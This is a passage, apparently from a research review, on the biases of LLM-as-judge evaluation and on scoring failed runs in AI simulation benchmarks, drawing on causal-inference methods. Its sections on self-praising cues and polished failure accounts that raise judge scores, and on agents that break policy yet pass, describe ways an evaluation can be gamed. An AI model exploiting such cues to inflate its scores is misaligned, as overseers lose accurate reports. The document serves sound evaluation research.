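Self-preference can also be a side effect of limited ability. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may accept its own wrong answer because it can't see the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by comparing models with others of matching ability. On one set of mathematics problems, the average measured self-preference fell by 99%. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

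Familiarity may explain part of the remaining bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that judges favor text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. It also cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. A system could therefore lose points for an unusual style or a less common language even if no model related to the judge is in the comparison.

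### Biases from the judge's own prompt

The scoring prompt can change many individual scores without changing the gap between two systems, provided that the judge uses the same prompt for both. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 32% to 46% of those from the small model Qwen3-8B, depending on the dataset. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores.

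Changes in a judge's scores can bring them closer to human ratings. GPT-4o agreed slightly better with human raters when the rubric ran from 5 down to 1. Adding a reference answer labeled as worth 5 changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores, and this kind of reference generally gave the best agreement with people. But reference answers labeled 1, 2, 3 or 4 pulled several judges' scores toward the labeled number, which would shrink the gap between any two systems.

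Example verdicts in a judge's prompt can raise its scores substantially. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small Llama model accept or reject answers to questions about videos, with four example verdicts in the prompt. When three of the four were acceptances, the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers in one dataset and 83.0% in another, while human annotators accepted 56.5% and 63.5%. When only one was an acceptance, the judge's acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the annotators' on both datasets.

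Ahmad and colleagues warn that mostly positive examples can create apparent gains. The danger is serious when an evaluator changes the examples between scoring the old system and the new one. If both systems are scored with the same examples, most of the effect should cancel. On the first dataset, the counts of wrong acceptances and rejections imply a slope of 0.18 with the mostly positive examples, and 0.17, 0.30 and 0.36 with the other three sets. The mostly positive examples raised the offset a great deal, but the slope stayed within the range of the others. All of these slopes are low, so this judge would hide most of an improvement with any of the four sets. The size of the mostly positive examples' effect is uncertain because there was only one such set, and it also contained a different mix of questions.

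### Labels and claims inside the output

Information about an answer's origin can affect one system much more than another. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six older judge models pairs of answers with invented labels. When the labels dated one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950, swapping them shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual questions and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing. The judges also favored answers attributed to experts most, followed by those attributed to people in general and then those attributed to LLMs.

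The judges almost never mentioned the labels when they explained their choices. On the factual questions, four of the six judges never mentioned the dates. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to check for this bias.

Xu and colleagues found that unfavorable claims had a much larger effect than favorable ones. When they added a note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful, Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by an average of 1.56 points out of 10. A note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by almost half a point. But stating that the answer had been "carefully revised and professionally refined" raised the score by about 0.8 points. This matters for evaluations of agents because two agents may do the same work, but only one may describe it as carefully checked.

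A strict prompt reduced the average score for unaltered answers from about 8.5 to 5.5, but unfavorable cues still lowered scores far more than favorable cues raised them.

The researchers also examined the hidden states of three open judge models, which are long lists of numbers a model computes as it reads a text. Ordinary answers produced hidden states that clustered together, while most answers with added cues produced states outside the cluster. Each kind of cue shifted the states in its own way, and about three to five directions could describe most of that shift.

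These shifts can cause biased scores. When Xu and colleagues added the shift for an unfavorable cue to the hidden states of an ordinary answer, the judge scored it as if the cue were present. Subtracting the shift from an answer that contained the cue brought its score back close to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. They note that the models may also produce biased scores in other ways. But the results make it unlikely that the bias is random noise, so averaging repeated scores from the same judge shouldn't remove it.

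### One impression can drive every dimension

Scoring several dimensions protects less against these biases than it seems to, because a bias in one dimension can spread to the others through the halo effect. For example, a polished report may score higher on factual accuracy because it reads well.

Halo therefore affects how much a bias changes the overall score. Suppose the overall score is the average of five equally weighted dimensions. If a judge scores one system half a point too high on style alone, that system's overall score rises by 0.1. If halo raises the other four scores by the same amount, the overall score rises by half a point.

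Correlated errors also make the five scores less informative. If k dimension scores have equally large errors, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent scores:

k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With a correlation of 0.8, scores on five dimensions are worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent scores. With a correlation of 0.26, the average halo on the Brazilian essays, they would be worth about 2.5.

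The correlation in the formula is between the judge's errors, not its scores. The scores would be correlated even without a halo effect, because good outputs are often good in several ways.

When a judge's overall impression of a system influences its judgment on every dimension, winning on all five dimensions is weaker evidence than five independent wins. Suppose a judge has a 30% chance of preferring the worse system on each dimension. It would prefer the worse system on all five about 0.2% of the time if its errors were independent, but 30% of the time if a single impression decided every dimension.

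### When a polite conversation hides a failure

A judge can also favor a system by failing to notice the kind of mistake that system makes. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied agents handling airline and retail customers in tau2-bench. The benchmark scores agents by comparing the final state of the company's database with the correct one. Im also had GPT-4.1-mini read each conversation, including the agent's actions, and decide whether the agent had succeeded.

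The benchmark's scoring failed 1,007 of 2,160 conversations, and the LLM judge passed 929 of those 1,007. When the judge evaluated a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time.

Human labels mostly supported the benchmark. Im and a colleague labeled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 conversations, without seeing either the benchmark's or the judge's verdict. Weighted to represent all the conversations, their labels agreed with the benchmark 81.8% of the time and with the judge 58.4% of the time, barely more than the 56.8% agreement that passing every conversation would have produced.

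If the human labels are right, the judge passed about 97% of the successes and 92% of the failures. Its slope was therefore only about 0.04, so a 10-percentage-point improvement would appear as less than half a point. The benchmark's own scoring had a slope of about 0.64.

In 11 of the labeled conversations, the agent made a change that company policy prohibited, such as canceling a reservation the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11. An agent that politely breaks the rules can therefore get the same verdict from this judge as one that correctly refuses.

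A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11. When also given the company's policy, it caught all of them, but it failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct, up from 11 without the policy.

The policy made this judge stricter, but also worse at telling good conversations from bad ones. Without the policy, it passed 80% of the fully correct conversations and 36% of those in which the agent had made a wrong decision about changing the database. With the policy, it passed 27% and 4%. The gap between the two pass rates roughly halved, from 44 points to about 23.

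### When can a judge's score replace a verifiable result?

GAUGE gives a more encouraging result on the same two types of customer service. Bodhwani and colleagues tested 25 agent configurations with models from six providers and compared the judges' average scores with verifiable success rates. Claude Opus 4.8's ranking of the configurations correlated at 0.94 with their ranking by success rate.

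This judge had several advantages over Im's main one: it was a stronger model, it knew the customer's goal, and its rubric put policy and task completion first. The agents also differed widely in ability, and each score was an average over about 150 conversations. The judge was much less reliable on individual conversations, where it would score a random successful conversation above a random failed one only about 73% of the time.

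The ranking was also unreliable for closely matched agents. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, Opus preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs, but it did so in fewer than 1% of pairs that were far apart. More than half of the pairs among the better agents were this closely matched. The 31% estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 12% to 50%, and some of the errors may reflect noise in the success rates.

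Averaging four judges' scores didn't improve on the best single judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Both methods ranked the worse agent higher in 27 of 87 close pairs. Leaving pairs unranked when their scores differed by no more than the expected noise reduced the error rate on the remaining pairs to 14.8%.

Customer satisfaction ratings did not indicate whether a conversation had succeeded. Three people rated 150 conversations without knowing the outcomes. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. Their ratings for respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return were equally uninformative, so averaging the five dimensions would not have revealed which agents succeeded.

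## What does an overall score mean when some simulation runs fail?

An overall score that includes failed runs combines how often a system succeeds with how good its work is when it does. Suppose an AI agent has to build a simulation of a factory, run it and report the results. If the simulation crashes, there are no results to judge, but the evaluator still needs a number for that run to average over all cases. The choice of number can change the gap between two systems as much as a real improvement would.

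Let p be the success rate, which is the share of cases in which the simulation ran and produced output that the judge can score. Let Q be the success-only score, the average over just those cases, and let f be the failure score, the average that failed runs receive. The overall score, O, is:

O = p·Q + (1 − p)·f

For example, suppose system A succeeds on 60% of cases with a success-only score of 6.0, and system B succeeds on 80% with a success-only score of 6.2. If failed runs score 3, the overall scores are 4.80 and 5.56, a gap of 0.76. If failed runs score 0, the overall scores are 3.60 and 4.96, and the gap nearly doubles to 1.36 even though the systems' work is the same.

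### How much of the gap comes from more successes?

The gap between two systems with the same failure score splits exactly into two parts. Writing Δ for B's value minus A's, and "mean" for the average of the two systems' values:

gap = Δp·(mean Q − f) + mean p·ΔQ

The first part comes from more successes and the second from better ones.

| Failure score | From more successes | From better successes | Gap |
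|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 × (6.1 − 3) = 0.62 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.2 × (6.1 − 0) = 1.22 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 1.36 |

Most of B's lead comes from succeeding more often, and only that part depends on the failure score.

The formula uses averages of the two systems' values so that nothing is left over. If we started from A's values instead, with a failure score of 3, the additional successes would contribute 0.60 and the better quality 0.12. The remaining 0.04 would come from both together, because B's additional successes are also of higher quality. Averaging splits this remainder equally between the two. Demographers have long used this method to explain differences between populations, such as in birth rates. *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* (Das Gupta, 1993), a manual for the US Census Bureau, traces it to a 1955 paper by Kitagawa. *Rate decomposition for aggregate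 data using Das Gupta's method* (Li, 2017) gives the two-factor formula used here and extends it to any number of factors.

Giving failed runs a lower score widens the gap, but it also adds noise, because each failure pulls the average down further. Suppose scores for successful runs have a standard deviation of 1.5. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting the gap of 0.76 takes about 94 cases per system, and the gap of 1.36 takes about 76. The gap grows by 79%, but the number of cases needed falls by only about a fifth.

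### A small change in the failure score can reverse a ranking

When one system succeeds more often and the other does better work when it succeeds, the score given to failed runs can decide which one ranks higher. In *DSEffi-Bench*, Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write code for 1,000 data science tasks. A program timed the correct solutions and scored their efficiency from 0 to 100, and incorrect solutions scored 0. No LLM judge scored the code, so the results show the effect of failures separately from that of strict judging.

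DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had nearly equal overall scores, 30.4 and 29.6, although DeepSeek solved 56.1% of the tasks and Kimi only 40.2%. Kimi's success-only score was 73.6, the highest of all 16 models, compared with 54.2 for DeepSeek. In the decomposition, DeepSeek gains 10.2 points over Kimi from solving more tasks and loses 9.3 from writing slower code. These two large differences almost cancel, so the small gap in overall score doesn't mean the models are similar.

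If incorrect solutions scored just over 5 out of 100 instead of 0, Kimi would rank above DeepSeek. GPT-5.4, which solved 66.9% of the tasks with a success-only score of 71.7, would stay ahead of Kimi unless failures scored about 69 or more. DeepSeek's lead over Kimi therefore depends on the failure score chosen, while GPT-5.4 would stay ahead of Kimi under any reasonable choice.

A score of 0 for a failed run has a different meaning on each scale. In DSEffi-Bench, the slowest correct solution to a task scores 0, the same as a broken program. *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a scale of 0 to 10 on which a complete failure scores 0 but a mostly failed run with no usable results scores 2. Raising the failure score from 0 to 2 would reduce the gap between systems A and B from 1.36 to 0.96.

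### How strict judging and failed runs combine

With a conservative judge, a large rise in the success rate can barely change the overall score. Suppose the judge gives every successful run a 4 and every failed run a 3. A 20-percentage-point rise in the success rate then adds 0.2 × (4 − 3), or 0.2 points, to the overall score. The ordinary judge also gave failures a 3, but it gave successes an average of 6.1, so the same rise added 0.62 points.

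This can happen even if the judge preserves every difference among the successful runs. Because of the floor effect, failed runs may have no more points to lose. Suppose a strict instruction takes 2 points off every successful run and leaves failed runs at 3. The success-only scores fall to 4.0 and 4.2, still 0.2 apart, but the gap in overall scores falls from 0.76 to 0.36. In general, taking d points off successful runs alone shrinks the overall gap by Δp·d.

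A developer who checked the strict judge only on successful runs would find nothing wrong, because its slope there is 1 and the compression appears only between successes and failures. A strict instruction can also widen the gap. If it lowered the score for failed runs from 3 to 1 and left the scores for successful runs unchanged, the gap would grow from 0.76 to 1.16.

Setting the failure score to 0 by rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Taking 2 points off the successful runs would then shrink the gap from 1.36 to 0.96, a 29% drop instead of 53%.

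Counting successes directly avoids the problem. If the judge always gave successful runs a 4 and failed runs a 3, detecting the gap of 0.2 in overall scores would take about 78 cases per system, the same as detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 80%. If its scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.9, as in an earlier example, detecting that gap takes about 396 cases per system, while counting successes still takes 78.

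If the judge chooses the failure score itself, it may also distort the comparison by scoring the two systems' failures differently. Suppose A writes a polished account of each failed run and gets a 4 for it, while B prints only an error message and gets a 2. A's overall score is then 5.20 and B's is 5.36, so the gap shrinks from 0.76 to 0.16. B still succeeds more often and does better work when it succeeds, but it loses most of its lead because the judge scores A's accounts of failure higher. The experiments on claims inside outputs showed that judges can respond to such presentation.

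### Why the success-only score can mislead

If we leave out failed runs, we don't have to choose a score for them, but the better system can look worse. Suppose a test has 100 cases. Both systems succeed on the same 60 easy cases, with A scoring 7 on each and B scoring 7.5. B also succeeds on 20 hard cases that A fails, scoring 5 on each. Both systems fail on the remaining 20.

B's success-only score is (60 × 7.5 + 20 × 5)/80 = 6.875, which is below A's score of 7. Yet B is better on every case that both systems solved, and it solved 20 cases that A could not. Those 20 cases lower B's average but don't affect A's, because a success-only score excludes failed runs.

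This is a selection effect. The success-only scores are averages over different sets of cases, and a case's difficulty affects both whether a run succeeds and how good the result is. A developer who makes a system more reliable should therefore expect its success-only score to fall, even if its results on the cases it already completed haven't changed.

The two-part decomposition has the same weakness. With a failure score of 0, B leads by 1.3 points overall. The formula attributes 1.39 points to more successes and −0.09 to their quality, as if B's work had become slightly worse.

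A comparison of individual cases gives a better split. It adds up:

- the share of cases where both systems succeed, times B's average lead on them
- the share where only B succeeds, times B's average score on them minus f
- the share where only A succeeds, times f minus A's average score on them

Cases where both systems fail contribute nothing to the difference in overall scores if both failures get the same score. In the example, the shared successes contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and B's additional successes contribute 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, for a total difference of 1.3.

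This version also shows regressions, cases that the old system solved and the new one fails. On 100 cases, a rise in the success rate from 60% to 80% could mean 20 new successes and no regressions, or 35 new successes and 15 regressions. A developer would want to investigate those 15 cases, but the success rates alone don't reveal them.

### The same problem in medical trials

Statisticians call this problem truncation by death. Suppose a trial tests whether a drug improves patients' quality of life two years later. Patients who die before then have no quality of life to measure. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, argues that their outcomes are undefined, rather than missing as they would be if a patient had lost a questionnaire. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) points out that the same problem occurs in studies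 of job training and wages, where unemployed people have no wages to measure.

Rubin uses an invented population in which each patient belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether they would survive with the drug and whether they would survive without it.

| Share of patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Survive, quality of life 900 | Survive, quality of life 700 |
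| 40% | Survive, quality of life 600 | Die |
| 20% | Die | Survive, quality of life 800 |
| 20% | Die | Die |

The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%, but the average quality of life among survivors is 700 with the drug and 750 without it. The drug lowers this average by keeping alive many patients in poor health who would otherwise have died and not been counted, not by making survivors' lives worse. B's success-only score was misleading for the same reason.

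The fair comparison uses only the patients who would survive with or without the drug. The drug raises their quality of life from 700 to 900. Rubin calls this 200-point difference the survivor average causal effect.

In medicine, no one can observe this group directly, because each patient either receives the drug or doesn't. A patient who survived with the drug might or might not have survived without it. Researchers have to estimate the effect from assumptions or from pre-treatment measurements, such as a patient's initial health.

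AI developers are in a much better position because they can run both systems on every case. The cases on which both succeed correspond to the patients who would survive either way, so the survivor average causal effect becomes a simple average over those cases. An agent may succeed on a case in one run and fail in the next, so running each system several times per case shows how much the set of shared successes depends on luck.

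### Four ways to report failed runs

No single number answers every question about a system that sometimes fails. The FDA, the US drug regulator, takes this view in its guidance on clinical trials, where the strategy for handling events such as death depends on the question that the trial asks. Applied to the 100-case example, four ways of reporting the results give these answers:

| Method | Question it answers | Result |
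|---|---|---|
| Success rate and success-only score, side by side | How often does each system work, and how good are its successful runs? | A: 60% and 7.0; B: 80% and 6.875 |
| Shared successes | Which does better work on cases that both can handle? | B leads by 0.5 |
| Failure score fixed in advance | Which is more useful overall, if a failure is worth this much? | B leads by 1.3 if failures score 0 |
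| Bounds | Does the conclusion depend on something we don't know? | B leads by 0.7 to 1.3 if failures score between 0 and 3 |

Reporting the success rate alongside the success-only score avoids having to decide how much a failure should count. It also shows large gains in reliability that a single average could hide. *SimuVerity* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build engineering simulations, similarly reports scores that count failed runs as zero alongside scores for only the runs that qualified.

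The success-only score is useful to someone who has chosen a system and wants to know what quality to expect when a run succeeds. It is a poor way to choose between systems, because readers will compare 7.0 with 6.875 and conclude that A does slightly better work.

Comparing models only on tasks they all solved corrects this error. Kimi might have earned its high efficiency score by solving only tasks that were easy to solve efficiently, so Gong and colleagues compared six models on the 131 tasks that all six had solved. Kimi still came first with 76.7, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 73.5, and the order of all six stayed the same.

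Gong and colleagues conclude that this rules out selection bias. It does for the 131 tasks, but these are only 13% of the benchmark and are probably easier than average, so we can't tell from them how efficient Kimi's code would be on the many tasks it failed. The researchers also compared the models two at a time, which discards fewer tasks because only two models have to succeed. Kimi's code was at least 10% faster in 39.5% of these comparisons and at least 10% slower in 23.1%.

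Requiring every system to succeed can leave very few cases. *Generating Energy-Efficient Code via Large-Language Models* (2025) compared six models on nine problems that all of them had solved, from a collection of 828. Adding one weak system can remove most of the cases, including those that best distinguish the strong ones. When systems are compared in pairs, the set of cases also changes with each pair, so a lead of 0.5 over A and a lead of 0.8 over another system may come from different cases and aren't directly comparable.

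Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026) make a related objection about medicine in *Causal Inference for All*: patients who would survive regardless of treatment are often healthier than the rest, so the effect on them may be a poor guide to treating everyone else. Similarly, comparing two systems only on cases where both succeed gives neither system credit for solving harder cases, which may be the main purpose of an upgrade.

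A fixed failure score does give credit for those cases, and it keeps every case in the comparison. In medical trials, researchers can assign a quality of life of 0 to patients who die, which lets them compare all patients in the groups to which they were randomized. But few questionnaires define a score for death, according to *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes*. Rubin objects that such a score "conflates facts with value judgments". If his four groups were the same size, scoring death as 0 would make the drug's average effect zero, even though the survival rate would be unchanged and the patients who survive either way would be 200 points better off.

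The objection is weaker for simulations, because developers can often estimate how much harm a failure does. If a failed run only wastes a few minutes and the user can start again, it may be reasonable to score it slightly below a poor success. If the user needs the result immediately, the failed run may be worth nothing. A run that appears to succeed but reports false results may be worse than nothing, since someone could act on them. Evaluators should set the scores for failed runs before seeing the results, so that they can't choose scores that favor their own system. They should also apply these scores by rule, so that neither a judge's strictness nor a well-written error report can change them.

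### What bounds can settle

When people disagree about what score a failed run should get, the evaluator can calculate the gap between the systems at the lowest and highest scores anyone would defend. The gap changes linearly with the failure score, so any score in between gives a gap within those limits. In the first example, where A and B had success-only scores of 6.0 and 6.2, B leads for any failure score below 6.8. No one would score a failure higher than a typical success, so the disagreement affects only the size of B's lead.

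Bounds are also useful when an evaluator hasn't published results for individual cases. Suppose readers of the 100-case test know how many successful runs received each score, but not which cases each system solved. A solved 60 cases and B solved 80, so they must have solved at least 40 of the same cases. If those 40 include all of B's 5s, B averages 6.25 on them. If they include none of its 5s, B averages 7.5. A scored 7 on every success, so on the shared cases B could be anywhere from 0.75 points worse to 0.5 points better. With results for each case, readers could see that B actually leads by 0.5 points.

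Assumptions can narrow the bounds, but they can also make them wrong. Without extra assumptions, the bounds on the survivor average causal effect in Rubin's example are −200 and 200, which only just include the true value of 200. If researchers assume that the drug never kills anyone who would have lived without it, the bounds become −150 and 0. These exclude the true value because the drug does kill a fifth of the patients. The equivalent assumption for an AI upgrade is that it causes no regressions. Developers who have run both systems on the same cases can check this instead of assuming it.

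### Repaired and unfinished runs

Some failures are not caused by the system under test. If a server loses power during a run, the score is missing in the ordinary sense, and the evaluator can run the case again.

It is harder to say how good a result would have been if the system's own mistake hadn't stopped the simulation. The equivalent question in medicine is what patients' quality of life would have been if no one had died. *The estimands framework*, a guide to defining what a trial measures, explains that this question usually has no clear meaning because no one can specify how the patients would have avoided death. An evaluator can sometimes specify how a simulation would have avoided failure, for example by correcting one wrong file path and running the code again. The resulting score applies to the system with that repair, so the evaluator should report the repair and make the same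 kind of repair for every system.

Long simulations can also fail partway through. Suppose system A's simulation crashes after step 4 and system B's after step 9. Both score 8 on each of the first four steps, and B scores 5 on each of the next five, which are harder. A averages 8 over its completed steps and B averages 6.3, so B looks worse even though it got further.

For patients who live for different lengths of time, Zhao and colleagues propose comparing treatments over the period when the patient would be alive under both, and describing the additional time under the better treatment separately. By this method, the systems in the simulation are equal on the four steps that both completed, and B also completed five more at an average of 5. Zhao and colleagues caution about comparing patients only at the last time point when both treatments would keep them alive, because a patient may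 already be close to death under the treatment with shorter survival but not under the other. A simulation's output may similarly deteriorate just before a crash, so averaging over all the shared steps is safer than comparing only the last one.

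## How do simulation benchmarks treat failed runs, and what does separating them show?

Several recent benchmarks for AI agents that build simulations score a failed run as 0 and average it with the successful ones. Separating the two often shows that a large gap between systems is mainly a gap in how often their simulations work. But this depends on what counts as success. Some researchers only require the program to finish, while others require a result that an independent check can reproduce.

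### From one ladder to separate scores

*MetaOpenFOAM 2.0* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts failure and quality on one scale from 0 to 7. Its agent sets up simulations in OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source program for computing how fluids flow, and extracts the numbers or graphs the user wanted. A run scores 0 if the agent can't generate the grid for the calculation, 1 if the grid works but the simulation doesn't run, 2 if it runs but doesn't converge on a solution, and 3 if it reaches the end. Processing the output earns a 4 or 5. A 6 means an LLM found the results valid, and a 7 means a person found them flawless.

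The average over 13 tasks, each run ten times, was 6.3, even though 86.9% of the runs scored 7. The rest must have averaged between 1.3 and 2, which means that many of them never completed the simulation. A system that scored 6 on 70% of its runs and 7 on the others would also average 6.3, but its developers would need to fix slight flaws in most runs rather than prevent failed ones.

Later benchmarks decide whether a run failed before scoring its quality. *Morpheus.AI* (Chandratre, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build simulations of living tissue from published studies. A program reruns each agent's final model without the agent. If the simulation fails or produces nothing that can be scored, it gets 0 and isn't sent to the LLM judge. Otherwise, the judge checks it against three to ten yes-or-no criteria, and the score is the weighted share it meets. The judge isn't given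 the outputs of the agent's own runs, which makes it hard for an agent to earn points with a polished account of a failure.

*SimuVerity* has stricter entry requirements. Its 101 tasks use Simulink, an engineering program for simulating systems such as electric drives and robots. The agent must deliver a model, the model must run, and it must contain the required parts and connections and produce valid test data. Models that meet all three requirements then go through simulated tests, and a program scores them on up to six dimensions, including accuracy, robustness and dynamic response.

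The overall score is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the dimension scores together, so a 0 on any dimension makes the total 0. A model that never ran therefore gets the same score as one that ran but scored 0 on accuracy. The choice of mean also affects which of the two best agents ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 42.86 to 41.72 with the geometric mean, but GPT-5.5 leads by 50.65 to 50.34 with ordinary averages.

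*Text2Sim* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) caps the scores of failed runs. Its agents turn a written request into a simulated scene and a video of it, and AI evaluators score the result from 0 to 100 for physical and visual quality. A run with unusable execution or video evidence can get at most 20 for physical quality, and one without a valid video gets 0 for visual quality. On one of the 42 tasks, pulling a tablecloth off a laid table, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no finished video and received 20 for physical quality and 0 for visual quality.

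That single failure, a missing video, has a large effect on the comparison with Claude Opus 5. Over all 42 tasks, Opus leads on physical quality by 88.60 to 86.59. If we leave out the tablecloth task for both systems, Opus's lead shrinks from 2.0 points to about 0.4. GPT-5.6 Sol leads on visual quality by 59.89 to 59.45, and leaving out the same task widens its lead from 0.4 points to about 2.1.

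### How much of a gap comes from failures?

*WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu et al., 2026) reports enough detail to separate how often several systems succeed from how good their successful runs are. In each of its 168 tasks, an agent writes code to simulate a physical scene, such as a cloth falling onto a sharp edge. A run scores 0 unless it produces a valid video and a valid trajectory, which is a record of the scene's physical state over time. A successful run gets the average of a visual score and a physical score. An LLM judge gives the visual score after looking at 20 frames of the video, and programs calculate the physical score by checking the trajectory against laws such as conservation of momentum.

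Almost every agent submitted something. Kimi K2.7 Code did so for 99% of the tasks, but only 38% of its tasks ended with valid output, compared with 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failed runs score 0, so dividing the overall score by the success rate gives the average score of successful runs. The table shows this average for two pairs of systems in WorldSolver and two in *SimuVerity*, where success means passing all three gates.

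| Systems | Success rates | Overall scores | Success-only scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.7 Code (WorldSolver) | 82% and 38% | 48.7 and 17.1 | 59.4 and 45.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 (WorldSolver) | 82% and 79% | 48.7 and 46.7 | 59.4 and 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3-Flash (*SimuVerity*) | 76.9% and 13.2% | 42.9 and 5.0 | 55.7 and 37.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max (*SimuVerity*) | 61.4% and 53.8% | 28.4 and 25.0 | 46.3 and 46.5 |

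GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Kimi falls from 31.6 points to 14.4 when we count only successful runs. Under the two-part decomposition in the previous section, 23.0 of the 31.6 points come from succeeding more often and 8.6 from doing better when it succeeds. Sol's lead over Claude Opus 5 nearly disappears when we count only successful runs, and the published success rates are rounded too coarsely to show which of the two is ahead on this measure.

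DeepSeek's lead over Qwen comes entirely from passing the gates more often. The lead is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the overall gap runs from −3.6 to 10.4 points.

The same calculation helps explain a drop in one agent's score. *SimuVerity* tested Claude Opus 4.8 on ten tasks it normally did well on, but stopped it from running simulations while it built its models. Its overall score fell from 78.5 to 7.9, mostly because only 4 of its 30 models passed the gates. Those four averaged about 59, so the change reduced the success rate far more than the quality of the models that passed.

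As the previous section explained, a judge that is strict only toward successful runs shrinks the overall gap but not the success-only gap. This could be happening in WorldSolver, where the prompt describes the LLM as "a strict visual benchmark judge" and includes an instruction to penalize missing events. The visual score is half of a run's total, so if that wording lowers every successful run's visual score by 20 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall lead over Kimi shrinks from 36.0 points to 31.6.

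Success-only scores have the selection problem described earlier, as the power electronics results in *SimuVerity* show. GLM-5.3-Flash's qualifying models averaged 77.2, and those of Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 58.5. But the overall scores imply that GLM passed the gates in only 2 of its 27 runs, while Opus passed in 12. GLM probably succeeded only on the easier tasks, so its higher average is no reason to choose it. The success-only scores in the table may likewise overstate the performance of the systems that fail most often.

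### Three measurements of the same lead

*PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured physical accuracy both with and without failed runs. Fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote programs that simulate scenes like a ball bouncing on a trampoline. Experts wrote 436 checks for the 200 test tasks, such as whether the first rebound reaches between 60% and 95% of the starting height. A program that crashes fails all of its checks. A separate set of tests measures errors in quantities such as momentum and energy, but only for runs that produced a trajectory.

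The researchers' own system, which uses several specialized agents, passed 70.6% of the experts' checks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 23.8%. On the tests that exclude failed runs, the figures were 81.4% and 35.3%. The gap barely changes, from 46.8 points to 46.1, which suggests that the system's lead doesn't come only from crashing less often. But the two measurements use different tests and tasks, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the effect of crashes.

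A small user study gives better evidence because it used only tasks on which all five systems produced a working program. Ten people rated the physical accuracy of the results for 40 such tasks on a scale of 1 to 5. The multi-agent system averaged 4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 3.2, so the multi-agent system leads even when failed runs are excluded.

The benchmark's main score, out of 100, leaves out these physical measurements. A program can earn 50 points for running and producing the right kind of video file, and another 50 for how well the video matches the request and how smoothly things move. On this score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat a smaller model that the researchers trained on the task, 35.9 to 35.4. But the smaller model passed more of the experts' physical checks, 28.9% compared with 23.8%.

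### Failed runs can make a judge look more accurate

Failures also affect how well a judge appears to agree with people. Chandratre and colleagues scored all 225 runs from an earlier version of their benchmark by hand. Their scores matched the automated ones exactly in 139 runs and differed by 0.059 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation was 0.93 and the slope was 0.95, so the automated scores were far less compressed than those of the essay judges.

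But a few failed runs can raise the slope considerably. Suppose 20% of runs fail and get 0 from both the rule and the human rater. The successful runs average 0.8 from both the judge and the human, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in the human scores, but differences between these runs are only half as large in the judge's scores. The judge's slope is 0.5 on the successful runs but about 0.93 over all runs, because the gap between failures and successes is much larger than the differences among successes. The judge would therefore appear almost perfect while hiding half of any improvement in quality among successful runs.

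This doesn't mean that the Morpheus.AI judge has such a low slope, but ruling out a low slope would require calculating it from only the runs the judge scored.

*SimuVerity* checked its scoring program this way. Two experts rated 30 of Claude Opus 4.8's models from 1 to 5 without seeing the program's scores, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with those scores. Twelve of the models had an overall score of 0, either because they failed the gates or because they passed them but scored 0 on a dimension. Among the other 18, the correlation was still 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.94), so the agreement didn't come mainly from obvious failures.

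This is good evidence that the program can rank successful models, though the sample deliberately included low, medium and high scores, which makes ranking easier. Every model came from Opus, so the check can't show whether the program treats other agents' work the same way.

WorldSolver compared its LLM judge with human raters only on runs that had produced a video. On 231 of these runs, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the human scores, while the correlation between human raters was 0.62 on a smaller shared set. The tasks differ from those in Morpheus.AI, and a set of runs without failures contains less variation for a judge to detect, so the lower correlation (0.73 versus 0.93) does not establish that WorldSolver's judge is worse.

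### A finished run may still be unusable

*EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies three tests to each fluid simulation. All the required steps must finish, the calculation must be numerically sound (for example, stable and converged), and the quantities the task asked for, such as a force or a flow rate, must meet the task's requirements. A result is accepted only if it passes all three tests, and missing evidence counts against it. The table shows how many of 126 tasks passed each test when four agent systems used the same language model.

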